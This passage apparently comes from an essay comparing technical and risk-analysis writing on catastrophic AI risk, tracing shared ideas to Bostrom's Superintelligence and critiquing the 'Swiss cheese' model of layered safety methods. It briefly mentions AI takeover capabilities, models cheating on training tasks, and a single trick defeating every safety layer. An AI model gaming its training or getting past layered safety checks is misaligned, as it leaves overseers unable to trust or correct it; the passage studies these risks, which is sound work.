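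The borrowed concepts most likely came from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Two of the four texts list it in their references, and Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter comes from *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the collection Bostrom edited with Ćirković. Baum also took most of the AI takeover capabilities he describes from *Superintelligence*. When a technical paper and a *Risk Analysis* article describe the same danger, both may be repeating the book. Other books may also have been sources, since *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* lists Ord's *The Precipice* but not *Superintelligence*.

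Some of the gap may also be reasonable, because a researcher who wants to stop a model from cheating on its training tasks has little use for the simulation argument or a colour scale for officials. The neglect is harder to excuse where a journal paper could have improved the technical work.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* uses a "Swiss cheese" picture in which each safety method is a slice with holes, and several slices together stop most hazards. The protection is much weaker if the same trick can beat every method, and the paper describes its picture as highly simplified. The review by Beard and colleagues in *Futures* could have pointed the ML researchers to Bayesian networks, which can model this kind of dependence between failures.
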